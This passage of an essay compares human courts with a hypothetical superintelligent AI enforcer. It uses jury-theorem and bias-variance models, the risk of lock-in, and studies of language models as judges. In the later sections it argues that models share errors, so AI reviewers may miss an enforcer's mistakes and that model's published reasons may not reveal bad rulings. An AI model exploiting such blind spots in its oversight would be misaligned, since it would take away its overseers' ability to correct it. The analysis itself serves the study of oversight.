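A neutral test would have to identify improvements without assuming that one side's view of the law is correct. One possible test is whether the old ruling rested on a factual premise that later proved false. The 2018 sales tax decision, *South Dakota v. Wayfair*, does well on this test because internet shopping had plainly changed what it meant for a business to be present in a state. The test is fairly objective, but few of the most bitter disputes are about facts. Even when a premise fails, judges may disagree about what follows. In *Slaughter*, both sides accepted that even in 1935 the FTC had exercised what lawyers would now call executive power. The majority concluded that *Humphrey's* had lost its foundation, while the dissenters concluded that the rule had never really depended on describing the FTC's power as non-executive, since the Court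 had kept approving similar protections after abandoning that description.

Another test is whether judges from opposing camps agree to the reversal, which makes it less likely that one side is simply getting its way. *Brown* was unanimous. *Wayfair* was five to four, but Law360's *Precedent and the Roberts Court in 4 Charts* points out that the liberal Ruth Bader Ginsburg voted with four conservatives, while Roberts dissented with three liberals. In *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), justices from both camps overturned two precedents almost fifty years old and required a unanimous jury to convict someone of a serious crime. *Dobbs*, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter* fail the test because every justice who voted to overrule was a Republican appointee and every Democratic appointee dissented.

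The justices can divide differently even on closely related questions. Ballotpedia notes that the Court decided *Trump v. Cook* by five votes to four on the same day as *Slaughter*. It left in force an injunction against removing Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve. The four dissenters named by the ABA Journal were all conservatives, so Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh must have voted with the three liberals.

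This test can mislead because both camps can share a mistake. *Plessy* and *Gobitis* each drew a single dissent, and justices from both parties joined each majority. A sound correction can also fail the test when one camp is wrong and will not change its mind. All four conservatives opposed overruling *Adkins*, for example, but few people now regret that it was overruled. Agreement across camps is therefore some evidence that an overruling was an improvement, but a lack of agreement is only weak evidence that it was not.

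The third test is durability: later courts with different members should keep a reversal if it is a real correction. The 1937 decision has lasted for almost ninety years. The 1976 ruling that protected state governments from federal wage laws, which itself overruled an earlier decision, lasted only nine years before the Court abandoned it. *Payne* has stood for thirty-five years, although Marshall thought it rested only on votes.

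If an average precedent has a 97% chance of surviving for fifty years, then survival is very weak evidence of its quality. Even *Plessy* lasted fifty-eight years. A quick overruling is more informative, but it may only mean that the Court's membership changed again. It will be decades before anyone can judge *Dobbs* by its durability.

Another limit is that none of the three tests measures moral error directly. Whether *Dobbs* or *Roe* was a moral mistake depends on facts about pregnancy, liberty and the status of the foetus that voting patterns cannot reveal. The tests are still useful, because people who disagree about abortion or presidential power could agree that *Wayfair* and *Ramos* look more like corrections than the three later cases do. But the evidence does not show whether the reversals people care about most improved the law.

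### Why the timing of turnover is not random

The star scientists' early deaths were more or less random, but vacancies on the Supreme Court rarely are. Justices can usually choose when to leave, and the president and the Senate choose their successors.

Many justices appear to time their departure so that a like-minded president can replace them. Kennedy retired in 2018, at 81, when Republicans held both the presidency and the Senate. Breyer retired in 2022, at 83, when Democrats held both. Each justice's seat went to one of his former law clerks. The successor in such cases is younger but does not necessarily view old rulings differently, because the president picks someone whose outlook is as close to the departing justice's as he can manage, or somewhat further in the same direction.

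Larger shifts tend to come when a justice leaves while the opposing party can choose the successor. Marshall left in 1991, in poor health, under a Republican president, and was replaced by Clarence Thomas, who disagreed with him about almost everything. Ginsburg chose not to retire in 2013 and 2014, when Democrats controlled the Senate and the presidency. She died in September 2020, and the Senate confirmed Barrett within six weeks. Control of the Senate can matter as much as when a justice dies. When Antonin Scalia died in February 2016, the Republican majority refused to consider President Obama's nominee, and Neil Gorsuch took the seat the following year.

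These accidents decided *Dobbs*. If Ginsburg had retired in 2014, there would probably have been only four votes to overrule *Roe*, and Roberts's narrower position would have controlled the result. Whether *Roe* was right or wrong, its fate should not have depended on when one justice chose to retire. People who see turnover as a way to correct errors have to accept that it also removes good precedents.

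The same calculation shaped the discussion of Alito's seat in 2026. He turned 76 that April, and commentators speculated about whether he would leave before the November elections, while a Republican Senate could still confirm his successor. If he retired then, a much younger justice with similar views could defend *Dobbs* for another thirty years. If he stayed and Democrats later held both the Senate and the presidency, his departure could make it possible to overrule *Dobbs*. With fixed terms, justices would no longer choose when to leave, though presidents would still choose the nominees.

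Presidents also choose nominees partly for how they expect them to vote on particular precedents. During the 2016 campaign, Donald Trump promised to appoint justices who would overturn *Roe*, and all three justices he appointed in his first term voted to do so. He had chosen them with that question in mind, so their votes were not three independent judgments that *Roe* was a mistake.

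## Mathematical models of independent and shared error

Mathematical models can estimate how much weaker the votes of several judges are as evidence when their judgments are not independent. They can also compare many courts that make different mistakes with one enforcer that makes the same mistake everywhere. Most of these models assume that a ruling is correct or incorrect by some standard that does not depend on the vote. Such a standard may exist even when people cannot agree on what it is, as with *Dobbs*.

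### The Condorcet jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the first of these models in 1785. In it, a group decides by majority vote between two answers, one of which is correct. Each member has the same chance of being right, which is greater than one half, and their errors are independent. By Condorcet's theorem, the majority is then more likely to be right in a larger group than in a smaller one (with odd sizes, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

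Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently. All three are right in 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3%, of cases. Exactly two are right in another 44.1%, since there are three such combinations, each with a probability of 14.7%. The majority is therefore right in 78.4% of cases, and with nine such judges the figure is 90.1%. The theorem also implies that adding judges makes the majority less accurate when each judge is right less than half the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right in 35.2% of cases with three judges and 26.7% with nine.

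*Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2012) uses Condorcet's jury theorem to calculate that a majority of 100,000 voters, each right 51% of the time, would choose wrongly about once in eight billion votes. Real electorates are not that reliable, so one of the theorem's premises must be false. Dietrich and Spiekermann think it is the premise that voters make their errors independently.

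### How shared causes limit a panel

Judges who never speak to each other can still make correlated errors. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine that in late 2007 a government asks a group of economists, who are kept from communicating, whether a recession is coming. The economists all read the same bank balance sheets and use the same theories about credit markets. If the balance sheets are misleading, most of the economists will be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) makes the same point about jurors who hear the same witnesses, and adds that shared language, concepts and methods have a similar effect.

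Larger groups can even do worse. In another of Dietrich and Spiekermann's examples, half of all problems are easy and half are difficult. Each adviser has a 99% chance of getting an easy problem right and a 49% chance of getting a difficult one right, so a single adviser is right 74% of the time. A large group's majority is almost always right about the easy problems and almost always wrong about the difficult ones, so it is right only about half the time. Accuracy falls slowly as the group grows, because 49% is close to chance. Nine advisers do about as well as one, and accuracy doesn't fall to 51% until the group has about ten thousand.

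Dietrich and Spiekermann prove a more modest theorem to replace Condorcet's. They assume that votes are independent once we hold fixed everything that influences more than one voter. They also assume that all voters are equally competent and face easy problems at least as often as equally difficult ones. For instance, a problem on which each voter is right 60% of the time must be at least as common as one on which each is right 40% of the time. Larger groups are then right more often, but only up to a limit. If 80% of problems are easy and 20% are difficult, no group, however large, can be right more than 80% of the time.

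In these terms, racial segregation was a difficult problem for American judges in 1896. Their shared assumptions made the wrong answer more likely, so ninety judges would probably have been even more likely to uphold segregation than nine. New judges raise the limit only if they bring different evidence or assumptions, and the justices who had replaced the *Plessy* Court by 1921 mostly did not.

### The effective number of judges

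According to *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2016), Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that very large groups are almost certain to decide correctly even when their members' votes are correlated, if the average correlation is small enough. Pivato's more general version requires the average correlation to shrink towards zero as the group grows. A court has only a few members, so it is more useful to know how much a given correlation reduces its accuracy.

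The effective number of judges is the number of fully independent judges whose pooled judgment would be as reliable as that of the actual panel. If N judges make errors with an average correlation of r, the formula is:

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

Averaging N independent estimates divides the variance (a measure of spread) of a single estimate by N. If each pair of estimates has a positive correlation r, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (N − 1)r, so a panel of N judges is equivalent to only N / (1 + (N − 1)r) independent judges.

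| Judges | Average correlation of errors | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 9 | 0.15 | 4.1 |
| 9 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| 9 identical copies | 1 | 1 |

However many judges sit on the panel, the effective number never exceeds 1/r, which is about 3.3 when the correlation r is 0.3. At that correlation, halving r on a panel of nine raises the effective number more than adding 91 judges does. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine AI models and found an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges.

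The formula assumes that every pair of judges is about equally correlated, and it is exact only for averages. It is a rough guide for majority votes, because they also depend on the source of the correlation. For example, nine judges might each be right 70% of the time, with a correlation of 0.3 between any two of them. If all nine adopt an expert's report in the same 30% of cases and think independently in the rest, their majority is right 84% of the time. If each judge instead separately defers to the same colleague in about 55% of cases, the correlation is still 0.3, but the majority is right only 73% of the time.

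The second version resembles *Gobitis*, in which at least three justices deferred to Frankfurter. The damage is greater in this version because, when the admired colleague is wrong, enough judges usually follow to carry the vote. Measuring r for a real supreme court is hard because it requires a list of correct answers that both the judges' critics and their defenders would accept.

### Bias and variance

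If a ruling sets an amount, such as compensation, we can measure its error by squaring the difference between the amount and the correct one. The average of these squares, the mean squared error, splits exactly into two parts:

mean squared error = (bias)² + variance

Bias, or systematic error, is the difference between the average award and the correct one. Variance measures how widely the awards scatter around their average.

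Suppose a factory's pollution does $100,000 of damage to each farm downstream. Courts award $80,000 on average, so the bias is $20,000. The standard deviation of the awards (the square root of the variance) is $30,000. Measured in thousands of dollars, the squared bias is 400 and the variance is 900.

| Who sets the award | Squared bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One court | 400 | 900 | 1,300 |
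| Average of nine independent courts | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Average of nine courts with correlation 0.3 | 400 | 340 | 740 |
| Nine copies that give identical answers | 400 | 900 | 1,300 |

Pooling independent judgments reduces the variance but not the bias, since the average of nine awards that tend to be too low also tends to be too low. Identical copies reduce neither. If an AI's answers vary somewhat at random, averaging many of its answers to the same question will remove the random part, but the mean squared error will never fall below 400.

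If a thousand farms receive an average of $20,000 too little, farmers as a group lose $20 million. Independent variation between the awards would typically change that total by about $1 million in either direction. The variation still matters to a farmer who happens to receive $30,000, but it does not favour factories as a class.

What counts as bias depends on which judges we average over. An assumption that all the judges of one generation share is a bias within that generation, but it is part of the variance between generations if the next one leans a different way. Turnover can therefore make a shared bias temporary. It does not help the people who live under the biased rule, because they live under the law of their own time and not an average over several centuries.

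### A hundred courts or one enforcer

As a second illustration, suppose 100 self-governing communities face the same new question, such as whether a commune owes a departing member a share of its property. Suppose also that any court or enforcer has a 5% chance of answering it wrongly.

If each of 100 communities has its own court, and each court independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, then five courts will be wrong on average. The standard deviation is the square root of 100 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 2.2. More than ten communities get a wrong answer only about 1% of the time.

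If one enforcer answers for all 100 communities, the expected number of wrong answers is still five, but there is a 95% chance that none are wrong and a 5% chance that all are. The standard deviation is 100 times the square root of 0.05 × 0.95, or about 21.8.

If ten wrong answers are exactly ten times as bad as one, the two arrangements are equally good on average. If harm grows faster than the number of errors, the single enforcer is worse, and harm probably does grow faster in a framework of voluntary communities. When five communities have a bad rule on leaving, people can compare them with their neighbours, and those who have not yet joined can avoid them. If every community has the same bad rule, there is nowhere better to go and no example to learn from. But correcting the single enforcer once corrects all 100 communities, while separate courts have to find and fix their errors one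 at a time.

The example also exaggerates the difference, because real courts read each other's opinions and share a culture. If the errors of the 100 courts had a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation would be about 12.1, more than half the single enforcer's. So the case against a single enforcer depends a good deal on how independent the human courts are.

### Rare errors that last a long time

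A superintelligent enforcer might well make fewer errors than a court. Whether it does less harm also depends on how long the errors last. In the simplest model, each error does the same harm every year until someone corrects it:

expected harm per ruling = chance of error × years until correction × harm per year

Suppose a court errs in 5% of its rulings and its errors last 29 years, the average age of the precedents that the US Supreme Court has overturned. Each ruling then causes an expected 0.05 × 29 = 1.45 years of harm. An enforcer that errs in 1% of its rulings does more harm per ruling if its errors last longer than 1.45 ÷ 0.01 = 145 years.

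The 29-year average probably understates how long the court's errors last, since it leaves out mistakes that nobody has corrected. If the court's errors lasted 60 years, the enforcer would break even if its own lasted 300. If the enforcer erred in one ruling in a thousand, it would break even with the 29-year court if its errors lasted 1,450 years. The break-even point depends on the ratio of the two error rates, so an enforcer that errs a fifth as often as the court breaks even when its errors last five times as long.

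If an error has the same chance of correction every year, an average life of 29 years corresponds to a chance of about 3.4% a year, and 145 years to about 0.7%. An enforcer can correct most of its errors much faster than this and still do more harm than the court, because a few very long-lived errors can greatly raise the average. Suppose it corrects 90% of its errors within a year, while the other 10% last for 10,000 years. The average life of an error is then about 1,000 years, and the enforcer does nearly seven times as much harm per ruling as the court. Almost all of that harm comes from lock-in, a state in which a rule has become extremely hard to change whether or not it is right.

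### Judges who overrule each other

These models treat rulings as separate events, but in common law each judge inherits the rules of earlier ones. *Overruling and the instability of law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2007) models what happens when judges with opposed biases inherit each other's precedents. In its example, a dog bites someone while off the leash, and the law has to say how aggressive a dog must be, on a scale from 0 to 1, before its owner is liable for not using a leash. A lower threshold favours victims over owners. The best threshold minimises the combined cost of dog bites and unnecessary precautions, so the model concerns efficiency and does not represent moral error as such.

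Some judges are unbiased, and the rest divide equally between favouring owners and favouring victims. Changing a precedent costs a judge a fixed amount of effort, so judges overrule only if the existing threshold is far enough from the one they prefer. Suppose for illustration that a gap of 0.2 is enough and that unbiased judges prefer a threshold of 0.5. The result depends on how polarised the biased judges are:

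- If they prefer 0.45 and 0.55, nobody ever bothers to overrule, and the first judge's rule lasts forever.
- If they prefer 0.35 and 0.65, the two biased groups overrule each other and the law swings between them, unless an unbiased judge happened to rule first.
- If they prefer 0.2 and 0.8, every group overrules the others, and even good rules do not last.

Overruling does not improve the law on average in any of these cases. If a biased rule is far enough from 0.5 for an unbiased judge to overrule it, a rule at 0.5 is also far enough from the biased judge's preference for that judge to overrule it. Corrections and returns to biased rules therefore cancel out. More polarisation makes the law worse, mainly by increasing the variance of the rules.

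This result depends on all judges finding it equally hard to overrule precedent. If it is easier for unbiased judges, perhaps because they are more capable and their colleagues respect them more, the law can settle on the best rule. In the 0.35 and 0.65 case, suppose unbiased judges need a gap of only 0.15 to overrule. They will overrule both kinds of biased precedent, and no biased judge will find it worthwhile to overrule them in return. But if the biased judges are very polarised, they will overrule the unbiased judges in return, and if they are also the more active reformers, the law will be even less stable.

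Gennaioli and Shleifer doubt that litigation favours good rules. Earlier economists had hoped it would, because inefficient rules cost people more and so give them more reason to go to court. But people also appeal when they expect sympathetic judges, and biased judges attract challenges to good rules as readily as unbiased judges attract challenges to bad ones.

In *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, Niblett, Posner and Shleifer looked for convergence in 465 state appeal decisions from 1970 to 2005. The cases concerned whether people in construction disputes could sue for purely financial loss, much the same question as in *Anns*. The law did not settle, and it developed differently in different states. This is evidence against the idea that judge-made law reliably converges on the best rule, but it does not show that biased judges prevented convergence.

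If the overruling model is meant to describe courts like those that decided *Brown* or *Wayfair*, I would most question its assumption that judges never learn.

Each judge in the model has a fixed preference, and overruling brings in no new evidence, so judges cannot change their views as Blackmun did. The model also assumes that the mix of judges stays the same. If each generation had a larger share of unbiased judges than the last, turnover would improve the law.

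In this model a single enforcer would never overrule itself, because its own precedents always match its preferences, so its first rule would last forever. If the enforcer was equally likely to have each bias, that rule would on average be no worse than the changing rules of the human judges, but it would permanently reflect whichever bias the enforcer happened to have. Gennaioli and Shleifer note that judges who live forever could keep to a good rule if they were patient enough, because each would be deterred by the threat that the others would go back to imposing their own preferences. This deterrent requires several judges, and Gennaioli and Shleifer consider the outcome unrealistic even then.

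### Judges who refine each other's rules

Distinguishing gives a more hopeful result. In a companion model from *The Evolution of Common Law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2006), a later judge distinguishes a precedent by adding a second relevant fact, how crowded the place was. The judge must keep the old threshold for aggressiveness but may hold owners of gentle dogs liable in very crowded places and excuse owners of fierce dogs in deserted ones.

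Suppose the two kinds of error are equally harmful and the first judge sets the threshold at 0.5. The model then gives an error rate of 25%. If an unbiased second judge adds crowding to the rule, the error rate falls to 12.5%. If the second judge strongly favours owners, and would have chosen a threshold of 0.8, it falls only to 17%. Errors in favour of owners make up 16 of those 17 percentage points, whereas errors under the first rule were evenly divided, so the law has become more accurate but also more biased.

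Gennaioli and Shleifer prove that distinguishing improves the law on average, however polarised the judges are, as long as changing the law takes little enough effort. They call this the Cardozo theorem, after Benjamin Cardozo's 1921 remark that "the eccentricities of judges balance one another". A judge who favours owners is as likely to follow one who favours victims as the other way round, so the biases offset each other on average, while the information added by distinguishing remains. When changing the law takes more effort, some disagreement can help, because judges who dislike a crude rule's bias have a reason to refine it, while like-minded judges may leave it alone.

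The theorem holds only if judges dislike every kind of error, even if they dislike some kinds more than others. A judge who cared only about protecting owners would use crowding as an excuse to free them all from liability. The new fact must also be relevant, and the judge must respect existing precedent. Even then, individual changes can do harm, especially when one extreme judge follows another.

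A single enforcer could also refine its own rules in this model, since even a judge who agrees with the precedent can find added accuracy worth the effort. An enforcer that favoured owners and began with a threshold of 0.8 would be wrong in 34% of cases, and could reduce this to about 23% by adding crowding to its rule. But 16 of every 17 errors would favour owners both before and after the change, because nobody with a different bias would revise the rule.

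## Experiments on AI judges and on errors shared between AI models

Whether an AI enforcer would have a lasting bias is partly an empirical question, and researchers have begun to study it in existing systems, mostly large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some experiments give a model a case that human judges have already decided. Others compare the mistakes of different models, which matters because a second AI can catch only errors it does not share with the first.

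### Two cases that federal judges had already decided

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The case came from the international war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The experiment used four versions of the case, varying how sympathetic the defendant seemed and which outcome the precedents supported (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, 2025). A judge who simply follows the law should respond to the precedents and ignore the defendant's character.

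GPT-4o followed precedent and was little affected by sympathy. The federal judges did the opposite, while a group of students in the same experiment behaved much like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model decide more like a human judge, but none worked. They call it a formalist judge, one who decides by the stated rule or precedent and gives little weight to sympathy or the justice of the result.

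Only about eight judges decided each version, so the experiment could have failed to detect a moderate effect of precedent.

Posner and Saran do not conclude that GPT-4o was the better judge. In a 2026 lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner noted that law students also apply the law rigidly, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He pointed out that models learn from the "official story" of the law. Published opinions give legal reasons for a decision and leave out whatever else influenced the judge. GPT-4o's formalism may well come from learning to judge the way judges claim to, though the experiments do not test this.

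In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), the same researchers gave a newer model, GPT-5, a task that 61 federal judges had done. Each participant sat as a judge in Wyoming or South Dakota and decided whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed a claim over a car accident. Wyoming has a fixed rule for this, while South Dakota's standard leaves more to the judge. The experiment also varied how much sympathy the parties deserved. GPT-5 chose the legally correct state every time, compared with 52% of the time for the judges, according to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*. Google's Gemini 3 Pro made no errors either.

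Tossing a coin between the two states would have been right about half the time, so the judges did badly. But Posner and Saran count every departure from the law as an error, and they admit that a judge applying a loose standard may depart from the obvious reading by using discretion the law allows. GPT-5's perfect score therefore shows that it applies a stated test reliably, but not that it would identify a bad test.

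### Law or justice, but seldom both

In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) studied formalism on a much larger scale. They compared GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. Their six experiments produced about 50,000 decisions on invented disputes in which a legal rule could conflict with justice in the particular case.

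The human participants gave some weight to both the legal rules and justice. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when told to do justice. They became somewhat less rigid when asked to consider sympathy for the parties or to predict what a judge would decide, but they remained far more rigid than people. Whoever writes the instructions therefore has a great deal of influence over the decisions. The same model could enforce very differently if told to "be fair to people who leave" instead of "apply the exit rule".

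Katz and Zamir also found that showing the models precedents had little effect, whereas precedent had strongly affected GPT-4o in the war crimes appeal. The precedents may have added nothing because the disputes they used already came with a clear rule, or these models may give more weight to a written rule than to past decisions. Which explanation is right would matter for self-correction, because a judge who puts the text first has a reason to abandon a precedent that misread it.

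Some experiments find models less rigid. In five experiments, *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) found that at least some models consider both a rule's text and its purpose when deciding whether someone has broken it, much as people do. The two can differ, as when the text of a rule against vehicles in a park covers an ambulance but its purpose does not. Considering purpose is less than a sense of justice, because a rule's purpose can be unjust, as it was with the railway law in *Plessy*.

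More recent models are also better at balancing rules and discretion. *JusticeAxis* (2026) tested whether a model's judgment in each case was closest to a sound judgment, a rigid application of the rule, or a use of discretion with no legal basis.

| Model | Closest to the sound judgment | Closest to the rigid one | Closest to the ungrounded one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 94% | 5% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 91% | 5% | 4% |
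| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84% | 12% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34% | 20% | 45% |

The three strongest models were too rigid less often than most of the weaker ones, and no more often than any of them. But their errors leaned towards rigidity, while the weaker models' errors leaned towards ungrounded discretion. A very accurate judge with a systematic error would show this pattern, making few mistakes but most of them in the same direction. The evidence is thin, however, because the percentages are based on only 128 cases. GPT-5.6 made eight errors, seven of them rigid, and Gemini made twelve, split almost evenly between the two kinds.

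### Consistent answers and the effect of wording

Katz and Zamir found that the models' decisions varied much less than people's. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) reports a similar result for criminal sentencing, where every model stayed closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges did. The paper suggests that models can therefore sentence more accurately than judges, but that follows only if the judges' average is about right. If judges as a group are too harsh, a model that matches their average is too harsh in every case. In terms of mean squared error, the study shows that the models have low variance, but not whether they have low bias.

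For *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), Jonathan Choi asked ChatGPT five legal questions, each rephrased 2,000 times, and found that the answers changed with the wording. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) quotes his finding that models' judgments are "highly sensitive to prompt phrasing, output processing methods, and choice of model". *Not ready for the bench* (2025) likewise found that models' interpretations of legal language are unstable and often differ from people's.

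These findings are compatible with the low variability that Katz and Zamir measured. A model can give nearly the same answer whenever it reads the same words and a different answer when the words change. This would be a serious weakness in a court, because the parties choose many of the words. A lawyer with a copy of the judge could test thousands of phrasings and find the ones that win.

Arbel and Hoffman think the problem is smaller when a model has more to read. They hid one negotiated term in real contracts and asked people and models to predict what it provided. Laypeople were right about half the time, practising lawyers 59%, and models 88%. Differently trained models kept giving the same answer, even with different prompts. Unlike most legal questions, this one had a known correct answer, and the models mostly agreed on it.

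The models were nearly perfect where the hidden term was commercially normal, but right only about 60% of the time where the parties had agreed on something unusual. That was still better than any of the human groups. An enforcer with the same tendency would read the agreements of ordinary communities well and make most of its errors on those of eccentric communities, which a framework for many ways of life exists to protect.

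Different models can also have opposite biases. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five leading AI systems made 158,388 decisions about whether to advise a party to break a contract when a more profitable opportunity came up and the other side could get full compensation. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Economists and moralists have argued about this question for decades, so neither answer is plainly an error. But if there is a right answer, one of these models is wrong almost every time. With a single enforcer, the choice of model would settle the question for every community.

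### What following precedent would have meant under Plessy

Being strongly affected by precedent is a fault when the precedent is as bad as *Plessy*. A formalist judge would have kept the schools of Clarendon County segregated, as the federal court did, because *Plessy* bound it. A single enforcer, like the Supreme Court, would have nobody above it to reconsider the rule.

More sympathy would not reliably have helped. In the war crimes experiment, the federal judges responded to how likeable the defendant seemed, which has nothing to do with whether the law is just. Most white judges in 1896 had more sympathy for white passengers than for Homer Plessy. Harlan's dissent relied on the general principle that the Constitution is colour-blind, and is arguably more formalist than the majority opinion.

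A formalist AI might have decided *Plessy* correctly in 1896 if it had started from the Fourteenth Amendment's promise of equal protection. But if the same AI gave precedent as much weight as GPT-4o did, it would probably have upheld segregation in 1927, when all the precedents supported it. This kind of formalism makes the first ruling on a question extremely important.

None of these experiments asked a model to decide whether to overrule a precedent. The nearest one, *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025), tested whether models can recognise an overruling. It used 236 pairs of cases in which the US Supreme Court had explicitly overruled itself. Five models were each given the full later opinion and asked which precedent it had overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered completely and correctly 73% of the time and GPT-5 71% of the time. GPT-5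 scored 82% when the overruling came after 1953 but only 35% when it came before 1882, though there were only 17 of these early pairs. Newer models probably do better. *LegalBench* (2023), an earlier set of legal tests, included a simpler task in which the model read a short excerpt and decided whether it overruled a previous case.

Recognising an overruling mainly tests reading, since human judges have already done the difficult part of deciding to overrule. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) comes a little closer to the problem of outdated law. It put 60 cases on Indian contract law to GPT-5.2, Meta AI and Perplexity. The models scored between 80% and 100% on two sets of cases about established principles. On ten cases about a 2018 amendment and related developments, GPT-5.2 scored 70%, Meta AI 50% and Perplexity 60%. The study suggests that the models have learned the old cases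 too well, which it calls "precedent overfitting", but it could not examine their internal workings to check. Ten cases are also too few to rule out that these cases were harder.

A proper test of whether a model would overrule a bad precedent would be difficult to design. A model asked today whether *Plessy* should stand will reject it, because its training data include *Brown* and seventy years of praise for that decision. Its answer doesn't show what it would have done in 1950. Researchers would need either a model trained only on older texts or an invented legal system with a bad precedent that nobody has yet criticised. Even then, the model would be reviewing someone else's precedent. To simulate a single enforcer reviewing its own, the model would first have to decide a long series of cases itself and then face evidence that one of its early rulings was wrong.

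### How often different models make the same mistake

If one AI can't be relied on to notice its own errors, other AIs could check it, but this will do little good in what researchers call a monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on the same model or very similar ones.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used existing results from multiple-choice tests to measure how often models give the same wrong answer. It looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, so that two good models would not seem alike just because both were usually right. In one set, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, each question had three wrong answers. Pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In another set, with 349 models and ten answers for most questions, pairs agreed 42% of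 the time, compared with 12.7% by chance.

Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. But a Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions both got wrong, although they have no publicly stated connection. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and size.

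When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked the mistakes they shared with it as correct. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own answers were wrong. A weaker AI reviewing a superintelligent enforcer might therefore object to good rulings and approve bad ones that it would have made itself.

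Some evidence suggests that AI models share standards in legal work too. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro graded AI-written reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. All three ranked the systems in the same order, but their individual grades correlated only weakly (0.16 to 0.33) with the consensus of human graders. The study concludes that the three models follow "a shared model pattern". However, the human graders barely agreed with each other about how comprehensive the reasoning was, so their consensus is an unreliable standard. More worryingly, the quality of the reasoning gave almost no indication of whether the predicted outcome matched the court's. Reviewers who rely on an AI judge's published reasons may therefore be unable to tell its good rulings from its bad ones.

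Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured shared forecasting errors by asking GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" outcome on 568 settled questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. Each model's error was its probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 across the three pairs. Excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made little difference. Spiro estimates that the three models are worth about 1.3 independent forecasters, and the formula for the effective number of judges gives about 1.2.

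Part of this correlation comes from how Spiro measures error. Suppose two people who know nothing about the questions separately pick random probabilities between 30% and 70%, and the outcomes are as unpredictable as coin tosses. Their errors would have a correlation of about 0.95 even though they share no bias, because both guesses are too low whenever the outcome is yes and too high whenever it is no. Spiro compares his figures with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but unless those studies measured error in the same way, the comparison exaggerates how alike the models are. Still, averaging such forecasts gains very little.

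The better evidence of a shared bias is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Spiro also found that people had made similar errors before ChatGPT existed. On technology questions, both the models and the Metaculus community overestimated the chance of "yes" by about 25 points. Across five subjects, the pattern of human errors closely matched the models' pattern, but five is a small number, only 16 of the earlier questions were about technology, and the match disappeared in later questions. If models inherit their biases from human writing, human reviewers from the same culture will tend to miss the same errors.

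### Ten copies in a market

Copies of one model should be even more alike. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, bet against each other on which of two answers to a question was true. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Running forty copies made almost no difference. The market of ten was right 67.6% of the time and a single copy 70.2%, a gap well within the margin of error.

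The copies could see the market price, so they may have influenced each other. But when copies of Llama answered separately, the correlation was still 0.59. Among four models from different companies, it was 0.40. At that level of correlation, ten forecasters would be worth about 2.2 independent ones, which is close to what Kohli found for a panel of nine models.

Begin and colleagues trace much of the similarity to a late stage of training, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that people or other models rate more highly. They compared versions of the same model before and after this stage. In one family of models, the correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger one. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of unrelated models, because the two versions share their earlier training. It also suggests that some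 of the correlation comes from how developers currently train models and could be different under other methods.

The questions were poorly suited to measuring independence because they came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and models that learn from the same internet will have learned the same ones. The largest model tested was also far behind today's best. But popular misconceptions are a fair stand-in for the kind of error that kept *Plessy* in force, since most people around the judges shared it.

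### What independence would look like

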